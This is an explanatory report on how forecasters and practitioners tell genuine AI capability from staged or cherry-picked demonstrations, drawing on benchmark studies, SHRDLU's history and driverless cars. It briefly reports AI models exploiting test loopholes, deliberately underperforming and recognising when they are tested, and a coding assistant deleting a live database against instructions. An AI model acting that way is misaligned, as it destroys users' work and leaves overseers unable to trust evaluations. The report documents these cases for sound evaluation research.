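# How forecasters and practitioners tell real AI breakthroughs from impressive demonstrations

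## Demonstrations, benchmark scores and capabilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems occasionally do something few people expected, such as appearing to hold a conversation about live video, repairing a large computer program, or proving a theorem. People then have to judge whether the system has gained a general ability or has succeeded in a way that will not carry over to other tasks and conditions. This question is nearly as old as the field. It arose around 1970 over a program of hand-written rules that conversed about toy blocks, and again in 2026 over AI proofs of open mathematical problems.

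In this report, a *demonstration* shows a system working on tasks or under conditions that the presenters chose. A *capability* is what the system can do across a class of tasks, including tasks its makers did not choose. A *breakthrough* is a gain in capability that is large relative to the earlier trend and holds up on new tasks. Most disputes about striking results are over how much capability a demonstration is evidence of.

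### Four things that people call demonstrations

On 6 December 2023 Google published a video of Gemini, its new AI model. A person talks, draws and moves objects on a table, and Gemini seems to watch and reply in real time. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had given the model still frames and typed text. The BBC's report, *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, compares several scenes with what really happened. In one, Gemini appears to invent a geography game, but the typed prompt had already given it the rules and an example of a right guess and a wrong one.

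In the video's cup trick, Gemini works out where a ball has gone after someone shuffles three cups. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which Google published the same day, describes the actual procedure. The prompt numbered the cups, stated where the ball began and gave two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap and the ball's new position written out. Gemini then worked out a third swap correctly on its own. Chen added that it "won't always get this challenge right" and that it sometimes failed when the swap involved two empty cups.

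Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the following week that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened them. She had a point about the outputs, but a viewer would have credited Gemini with following live video and speech, and the footage was not evidence of either. In a *staged showing* like this one, the presentation alters the task that the system appears to have done. The simple remedy is to ask for the exact inputs.

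In a *selected success*, the system really did what the audience saw, but the presenters chose that result without disclosing how many attempts they made or which tasks they tried. David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, recalls in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that papers of the period usually described an "experiment" that consisted of running the program on three small inputs and getting the desired outputs. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, sees a similar habit in people who are impressed when a model writes a computer game from a single prompt, since the training data are full of such games. His evidence is anecdotal, but his proposal to write down the hypothesis and the pass mark before looking at any results is sound even if the anecdotes are not typical.

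A *benchmark score* comes from a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that are the same for every system, so a developer cannot quietly drop the tasks its system fails. But the developer often runs the test and decides which scores to publish. The strongest evidence is a *result under outside control*, where someone else sets the tasks, keeps them secret until the test and counts every attempt.

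### One success and many tries

Most current AI systems are partly random, so the same request can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If a system succeeds at a task on 5% of its tries, the probability that it fails fifty independent tries in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A presenter who records fifty tries therefore has about a 92% chance of capturing at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, reaching the same 92% takes about 250 tries, which is not difficult when the tries are automated.

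Researchers distinguish *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, from *pass^k*, the chance that all k do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a database) that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three tries, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure is an upper bound on what the system can do with retries, and the second measures its reliability. One success in a thousand tries may be enough where a program can check every answer, as it can with some mathematical proofs, but an airline needs to know pass^k.

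The arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but in real systems the chance varies from task to task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task twenty times. A program then checked whether the records had ended up in the right state. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, succeeded on 66.50% of tries and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all twenty. If its chance had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them on all twenty. It is more or less reliable on nearly half of the tasks and fails sometimes or always on the others. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded on 51.70% of tries. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, so a film of its best runs could cover almost nine tasks in ten, but it completed only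 10.93% every time.

Better average scores have done little to close this gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each task five times. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task. The result is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, which keeps consistency separate from capability. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Most of the models coped with faults the researchers introduced into their tools, but many still had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. The study covers two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

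The same reasoning applies to failures. When every recorded try fails, the usual estimate of pass@k is zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true chance of success may not be. A system with a 5% success rate will fail twenty tries in a row about 36% of the time. A few failed tries are therefore about as weak as evidence as one good clip. Published scores often have little more evidence behind them. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the success rate for a single try, and too often they base it on a single run.

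### How a test score can mislead

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than those who never saw them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real repairs to public software. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the tasks.

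The effect of leaked test questions varies greatly from model to model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public models on 20 benchmarks. After answering one programming question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test with their official solutions, including a misspelling in the original. Marking every leaked question wrong cut its average score from 85.17, the highest of the four, to 68.55, the lowest, while a DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a leaked question without relying on memory. Altered tasks are perhaps a fairer check. Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept most of its ability on 89 coding tasks, scoring 83.8% on the original versions and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Some of that drop may come from the changed tasks being harder.

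The standard defence is a *held-out test*, whose questions the system and its developers have never seen. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every benchmark hold back some questions in this way. It notes that models did markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, than on GSM8K itself.

GSM8K also illustrates *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports the claim people base on it. A high score on fresh GSM8K questions is good evidence that a model can solve school word problems. People have also treated it as evidence of general "reasoning", but it is much weaker evidence of that. Bean and colleagues give a second example, the AIME. Students take this exam without calculators, so it uses numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score would not predict how well the model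 handles large ones. Of the 445 benchmarks the team reviewed, 53.4% came with some argument for their validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Benchmarks can also mark correct solutions wrong. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned. Because of these flaws, a model with no prior knowledge of the answers could hardly have scored much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a plateau near 80% would largely have reflected defects in the benchmark rather than a limit on the models' ability.

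### The state of testing in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are named after. On others, most leading models score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them, a problem known as saturation. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

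Performance is also "jagged", in that a system may solve graduate-level science questions and miscount the objects in a picture. Success at a hard task therefore doesn't show that a system can do everything easier, although that inference works tolerably well for people. The required success rate matters too. The best systems of late 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but for 80% success the tasks had to shrink to about 25 minutes. Those lengths soon went out of date, but they show that changing the required success rate can produce a fivefold difference in task length for the same systems.

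Testing has recently become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Scores can overstate a model's ability, as when some models exploited loopholes in a test, or understate it, as when some performed below their ability in experiments.

### Who judges, and on what evidence

Forecasters, who assign probabilities to future events, work mostly from published scores, trend lines and company announcements. They can compare a result with the earlier trend, which a breakthrough by definition has to beat, and others can score their predictions once the forecast date arrives. When a success is reported, they seldom see how many other attempts failed.

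Researchers at the company that developed a model see its failures, its training data and the company's unreleased models. The company keeps much of this private, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons, and has an interest in the result looking good. Outside researchers can rerun a public model, reword the tasks and try the obvious control experiments, which Chapman finds missing from many celebrated results, but they usually cannot check what was in the training data.

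Engineers have long experience of using a system on work that was not chosen to impress, which other groups cannot easily get. However, that experience comes from one kind of job, and few engineers keep count of the system's successes and failures. Open-world evaluations are meant to make such experience more systematic by closely studying an agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks. Experts in the relevant field, such as mathematicians reading an AI proof, are the best judges of whether a result is correct, new and difficult, but they often see only the finished product, with no record of the attempts or the human help. These groups may disagree simply because they have seen different evidence.

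### Two ways to be wrong

When people mistake a showcase for a breakthrough, organisations can end up handing work to systems that cannot do it reliably. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They observe that if an agent gets one task in ten wrong, with no pattern to its failures, it can still help a person who checks its work, but nobody should let it work alone. The same mistake can lead researchers to waste years on a method that worked only on its benchmark, and governments to write rules for abilities that do not exist.

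The opposite error is to dismiss a breakthrough as a mere demonstration. This does less harm at first, but it later leaves people unprepared for what the system can do, with staff not retrained or no safeguards against misuse. This error is also harder to rule out by testing. One clean success under outside control shows that a system can do a task, but even many failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too soon.

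Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. How much proof to ask for depends on which mistake would do more harm. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, though they had not shown that the models could do so. They released the models with extra safeguards, accepting a possible false alarm because missing a real danger would have been far worse.

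## SHRDLU and the expectations that rule-based software leaves

People tend to judge a new AI system by what they have learned from ordinary software, which follows instructions that people wrote. SHRDLU is an early, impressive example of such software. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described it in his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970). A user typed English sentences, and the program printed English replies and moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table shown on a screen. Some observers mistakenly took it for the beginning of machines that understand language.

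### From a typed sentence to a moved block

Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a session in which the user's first command is to pick up a big red block. A green block is on top of it, so the program moves the green block to a free space, lifts the red one and prints "OK".

SHRDLU first looked up each word in its dictionary. The entry for "cube", for example, placed cubes in two rough categories, rectangular things and things the arm could move, and included a test for recognising a cube as a block with equal dimensions. The entries for words such as "the" and "one" were small programs that searched the earlier conversation.

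A parser worked out the grammar, using a separate procedure for each kind of phrase. One procedure recognised the sentence as a command. Another looked for a word like "a" or "the", then any adjectives, then a noun, to pick out "a big red block".

The program then turned the phrase into a search through its stored facts, simple statements such as "B1 is a block" and "B1 is red". In Winograd's longer example, "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the search had five steps: find a block, check that it is red, check that its dimensions are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. Whenever a check failed, the program went back to its last choice and tried another object.

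Once the search had found an object, say B1, SHRDLU ran its procedures for picking things up. It checked that the arm could move B1 and was not already holding it. If the arm held something else, another procedure put that down first. A procedure named CLEARTOP then checked whether anything stood on B1, removed it if so, and repeated the check until nothing was left. The arm could then move to the centre of B1's top, grasp the block and rise.

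These procedures called one another, and SHRDLU kept a record of which goal had led to which. Later in the session the user asks why it picked up a green pyramid, and it prints "To get rid of it". As the user keeps asking why, each answer gives the next goal up the chain, until the program reaches the original command and prints "Because you asked me to". Each answer only required the program to look one step higher in its record, though the exchange looks like self-knowledge.

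The stages also overlapped, which was new at the time. When the user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the name of a single object. Before parsing any further, the program searched the scene and found no blue pyramid on a block. The parser then tried the other reading, in which the block is in the box. The program also used earlier dialogue to work out what a phrase referred to. At first it could not carry out "grasp the pyramid" because there were three pyramids. After it had mentioned one of them in an answer, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one.

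### Why each new subject needed new rules

A user could teach SHRDLU new words. In the same session, the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then built one. This worked because Winograd had already written the procedures for stacking and the definitions of stacks, cubes, pyramids and the colour green. The user was combining existing rules and could not have defined "birthday" or "debt" this way.

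SHRDLU had gaps even within the blocks world. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program replied that it did not know, because the scene contained no example and SHRDLU could not inspect its own procedures to find out. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. A child would explain that pyramids have points, but Winograd had written no rule from which the program could derive this.

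Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, put SHRDLU's vocabulary at about 175 words and doubted that their definitions could ever be extended to ordinary English. "Block" can also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition, and SHRDLU's simple categories gave it no way to choose between such meanings. SHRDLU defined "pick up" as a set of instructions for an arm above a table, and Wilks said that Winograd had described one use of the verb without capturing its sense. That definition would not help with a sentence about picking up one's bags from the platform and running for the train.

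Winograd gave an example of how much was missing. Someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. A listener works this out by knowing that tools will not mend a bottle, that a broken bottle spills its contents, that Coke damages a polished surface, and that people usually mention a mishap to explain what they want. A programmer could write rules for all of this, but they would be of little use for a sentence about a bank loan or a football match. Winograd limited SHRDLU to toy blocks because people use too much knowledge to understand something like a newspaper for anyone to program it all.

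SHRDLU was capable within its small world. It did what the film of it showed, and it could handle many sentences about blocks that Winograd had not prepared. Although Wilks criticized the program, he called it good research, since few earlier AI programs could find any structure in a reasonably complex English sentence. But people drew mistaken conclusions from it. The university lecture notes *Winograd's SHRDLU* reproduce one admirer's opinion that such systems "undoubtedly herald the future" of conversation with computers.

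Winograd himself was more careful, and warned that a program's output can be misleading because its author may have chosen a problem that happens to suit a special-purpose solution. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. When a sentence contained the word "mother", it answered "Tell me more about your family", and many people thought it understood them.

### The critics of the 1970s

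The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, objected to the idea that a program like this was even a first step towards real intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his account of the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a single line towards real intelligence, so that every improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

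The brothers applied the argument to SHRDLU in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988). Researchers had hoped to build many small worlds like Winograd's, make each more realistic, and join them together. The Dreyfuses replied that everyday life does not consist of separable small worlds. Business and theatre make sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns, so a program would need common sense before it could deal with either, and could not acquire it by combining them. By 1988 they could also point to more than a decade of failed attempts to encode common sense in more elaborate data structures.

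The Dreyfuses were right that a method's early success on a small problem does not show that it will keep working as the problem grows. But no one can use the fallacy to identify which early steps will lead nowhere, because a method with a great future may look just as trivial at the start as one that fails.

Drew McDermott, who had written a language program at MIT himself, criticised his colleagues' "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). As Ireson-Paine summarises it, programmers were naming parts of a program after what they wanted it to do instead of what it did. In a passage Mitchell quotes, McDermott proposed renaming a procedure called "UNDERSTAND" to "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding.

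The test works well on SHRDLU. When asked whether the table can pick up blocks, the program answers no because its dictionary entry for "pick up" requires a subject labeled ANIMATE, and its entry for "table" has the label INANIMATE. If Winograd had used "G1" and "G2" as labels, the program would have given the same answer, and nobody would have thought that it knew anything about living things. CLEARTOP does better on the test, since the procedure clears the top of a block, whatever the procedure is called. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of modern benchmarks, such as "reading comprehension".

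The most damaging review of the period came from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided the field into three parts: advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill saw respectable progress in the first two, though less than researchers had promised, and reported widespread disappointment with the third. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

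Lighthill gave the *combinatorial explosion* as one general cause, in a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows far faster. If each word has three meanings, a four-word phrase has 3^4, or 81, possible readings, and a ten-word phrase has 59,049. SHRDLU largely avoided the problem because it had few words and a small scene to check them against, advantages that a program for ordinary English would lack.

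According to Wilks, Lighthill nevertheless saw SHRDLU as one of the few hopeful signs in the field. About a year later, Winograd had stopped working on the program and begun another on entirely different principles. In his lectures he said he would now do many things very differently. SHRDLU could not handle hypothetical statements, accepted only a few kinds of new information, and had almost no model of what the other person in a conversation was trying to say. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Winograd later "lost faith" in AI and came to teach Martin Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science course at Stanford.

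Wilks noted that Winograd had never really tried to extend SHRDLU to other subjects, so in 1974 the case against it still rested mostly on argument. The failure of later researchers to get from small worlds to ordinary language by writing more rules, rather than any single test, showed that SHRDLU's ability was limited to a very narrow field and was not the breakthrough people had seen in it.

Over the same years, researchers made the opposite mistake about learned systems. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Mitchell recounts that after a Navy demonstration in 1958, the New York Times reported hopes of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer could not do certain simple tasks, such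 as telling whether the number of dots in an image is odd or even, unless it was impractically large. The proof did not cover networks with several layers, but Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to such networks to be "sterile". Most of the field considered the question settled, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on the kind of network that, with many layers, is the basis of today's learned systems.

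### What written programs teach their users

People who work with hand-written programs, whether SHRDLU or a payroll system, form some sensible beliefs about them. Each ability exists because someone wrote it. A failure points to a missing or faulty rule, a repair is local and lasting, and the same input gives the same output. The steeple episode fits these beliefs. SHRDLU stopped at the word and reported it as unknown, the user defined it, and the word worked from then on.

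Developers build a large language model differently. They choose a general design and a huge body of text, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. Further training makes it more useful and better behaved. Developers write the software for this process, but they don't write rules for tasks such as summarising a letter or translating a poem.

The developers therefore have no list of the model's abilities. They can try to improve a model at tasks they can measure, such as writing code, but they find out what it can do by testing it. Users have sometimes found abilities the developers did not know about, such as guessing where someone took a photograph. Reading the training data instead of testing the model would be impractical. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, contains roughly 11 trillion words, and a person reading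 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to finish it. A programmer could look through SHRDLU's dictionary and establish that the program had no information about money, but for a learned system, a claim that it cannot do something needs evidence just as much as a claim that it can.

Language models' failures are also harder to interpret. When SHRDLU went wrong, a programmer could trace the error to the procedure responsible. A language model's error usually has no single source in the program, because it results from the combined effect of many numbers, which reflect many documents. Researchers can sometimes work out part of what happened inside the model, but they generally cannot identify the cause and correct it. Observers may then disagree about whether the model lacks an ability or merely failed to use it, as they did over GPT-3's wrong answers in 2020.

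Successes have the same problem. If SHRDLU correctly found a cube that supported a pyramid, it had used a rule that would work for other cubes. Mitchell describes how learned systems can instead pick up *shortcuts*, patterns in the training data that happen to go with the right answer. A system that relies on a shortcut gives correct answers for the wrong reason and fails when the pattern is absent.

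The belief that repairs stay local was never quite true, even of rule-based programs. *Understanding Lisp Programs Towards A Programmers Apprentice* (1974), a paper from MIT, discusses a "barrier of complexity" that SHRDLU had run into. Some parts of the program had become so entangled that only a few experts could safely change them. The difficulty came from the relationships between parts as well as the program's size, because the number of relationships grows considerably faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, for example, and twenty can form 190. Still, a programmer could change one procedure in SHRDLU without altering the text of the others, and could work out which of them used it.

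Training offers no such separation. Developers usually try to remove a fault by training the model further on examples of the right behaviour, which can change numbers in the model that also affect quite different tasks. The fault may disappear from every prompt they test and still appear when a user words the request differently. A company's announcement that it has "fixed" a problem is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is gone than it would be for a spreadsheet program. Developers can also add ordinary code around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, and this code works like a normal software repair.

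An ordinary program that does something once will normally do it again under the same conditions. A language model can in principle also give the same output for the same input, if its operator fixes every setting and the source of random numbers. But most public services deliberately vary the output, and small changes of wording can alter it too. An audience that expects a learned system to repeat itself like an ordinary program will take one recorded success as proof of reliability.

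### Whether AI is still software

Some programmers object to the whole contrast, and they have a good case. A language model runs as code on a computer, and most ordinary programs also combine code with data. Plenty of ordinary software uses random numbers, contains parts generated by other programs, or fails for reasons nobody can find. Programmers can write automatic tests for a language model just as they do for other software. Thinking of AI as software also has a practical benefit, because people who do so already know that it can break or be misused, and they ask how it was tested and what happens when it fails. Those who have learned to think of it as something else may drift into speculation about what sort of being it is.

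The objectors are right about the definition, and "AI is not software" is a poor slogan. But their argument does not justify the four beliefs. It mostly shows that these are rules of thumb that hold much better for some software than for other software, and worst for learned systems.

In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at the car maker Tesla, called hand-written code Software 1.0 and neural networks Software 2.0. In Software 2.0, people specify a goal, choose a rough design and collect examples, and training produces the program. The data set takes over much of the role of source code, so programmers change the program's behaviour mainly by changing the examples. Most current products contain both kinds, for instance a learned model that writes a database query and ordinary code that runs it. Which part produced the result in a demonstration matters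 because a user can reasonably expect the ordinary code to behave the same way next time.

### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured what people infer about a model from a single answer. They asked each participant how likely a language model was to get a question right. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers call the rule linking the observed answer to the new estimate the *human generalization function*. They collected 18,972 examples with questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and 22 from a set of tasks designed to be hard for language models.

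In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. An answer about a television comedy, for example, seems to have no bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage.

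People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT would rank the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the observed answer was right. Mistakes had more influence than successes. BERT's estimated chance that a person would revise an estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a correct one. In one example, people gain little confidence in a model's ability in chemistry when it correctly answers an easy question about colours, but they come to doubt that ability when it gets the question wrong.

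This way of reasoning works quite well for hand-written programs, where difficult procedures often call simpler ones, but less well for language models. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity and then failed a plain arithmetic question. It kept track of players changing positions in one football puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it got wrong.

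A better model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But suppose users see that the first is limited and give it only arithmetic. It then gets everything right. If they conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

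To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight of them on 500 sampled pairs of questions. They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results. If b is the belief that the model will answer correctly, a correct answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α(1 − b), where α is the weight given to mistakes. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. A user who gives mistakes this weight should rely on the model only when b is greater than α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The scores for three of the models were:

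| Model | Relies above 50% | Relies above 90% | Relies above 95% | Relies above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best when mistakes mattered least but fell to last place when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The reversal appears in the data but is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people still give the model a little over a 60% chance of getting them right. The more solid finding is that people were about equally overconfident about the failures of a strong model and a weak one.

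The results also call for caution because the beliefs in this test came from BERT's predictions, not from people using GPT-4 or Alpaca, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Participants saw one answer, whereas regular users see thousands and may learn where a model is weak. The experiment also cannot show where people's expectations come from, and they may come as much from experience with human experts as from experience with software.

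### How the same beliefs lead to opposite mistakes

People who assume that a language model's abilities build on one another, the way a programmer would design them, can draw opposite conclusions from the same behavior. Suppose a model solves a difficult physics problem and then miscounts the letters in a word. One observer thinks a program that can do the physics must be able to do everything simpler, treats the miscount as a small bug the company will soon patch, and gives the model work it cannot do reliably. Another thinks a program that cannot count letters has no proper rules for reasoning, decides the physics answer must have come from its training data, and stops paying attention.

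SHRDLU also gave people reason to expect that general language ability would arrive slowly, one subject at a time, because its author had to write new rules for each subject. That expectation is too pessimistic for learned systems, because a new round of training can improve performance on many subjects at once. A list of SHRDLU's failures stayed accurate until someone wrote the missing rules, whereas a similar list for a language model may be out of date when the next version appears, though some of the old failures may well remain.

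In 2023 Donald Knuth, a widely respected programmer who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, published ChatGPT's answers to twenty of his questions, with comments. He was impressed by how well it wrote, pointed out a number of errors, and decided to leave the study of such systems to others. In early 2026 he reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem was to divide the links of each network in a certain family into three closed routes, each passing through every point once. A friend, Filip Stappers, had given the problem to the model, which found a construction for networks of odd size, and Knuth wrote the proof that it works. He said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. His 2023 comments were a fair account of that year's ChatGPT, but he could not have predicted from them what a model would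 do three years later.

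## Driverless cars from first demonstration to public service

In 1995 a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for almost all of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel 25 years later, and initially only in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. The early drives were real and driverless cars eventually arrived, but most companies that set dates for them were badly wrong.

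### Early drives, races and rides

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalls that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. The Carnegie Mellon car, Navlab 5, later went much farther, covering some 2,850 miles, mostly on interstate highways, where nobody crosses on foot. Its computer only steered, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brake. The computer steered for about 98% of the distance, and the people on board steered for the remaining 50 miles or so, which an empty taxi would have had to handle on its own.

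DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then ran several races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless run over 150 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and all but one of the 23 finalists beat the previous year's best distance. Because DARPA chose the route, the 2005 results were strong evidence of rapid progress at desert driving. They were weaker evidence about driving in cities, and even the 2007 race took place in a mock town.

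Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the investment firm a16z that about a dozen people from the races started Google's driverless car project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Andrej Karpathy, who later worked at Tesla, took an early ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he remembers the drive as perfect and says he thought the product was very close. He could not have judged how close from one perfect ride, because a car that needs rescuing on one ride in ten still drives the other nine without a fault.

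### What the companies forecast

In March 2017 Brooks saved a list of the dates that industry leaders had given for driverless cars. By the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 forecasts had come due, and none had come true, even late, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Ford had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021, but Ford and Volkswagen instead closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) put the actual number at zero.

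Chris Urmson, who had helped pioneer driverless cars at Google, made a much better forecast. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, in 2019 he expected a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years, and thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, to the public in October 2020. According to Brooks, it aimed to reach 100 rides a week by the end of that year. In 2022 General Motors' Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco with about 32 cars, which ran only in good weather, from about 10:30 p.m. to 5 a.m. Brooks took three rides and found that the cars avoided congestion and made three right turns instead of a difficult left, so a trip took about twice as long as with a human driver.

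In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service, then disbanded it in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) suggested that sceptics felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. But Waymo grew quickly soon afterwards.

By September 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. In October, Waymo opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it was adding nearly 250 square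 miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

California's regulator publishes ride counts, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of every ride. Because passengers choose their trips, these rides are much better evidence of a capability than any demonstration. But Waymo chooses the cities and roads, and it can withdraw from conditions that prove too hard. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) notes that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

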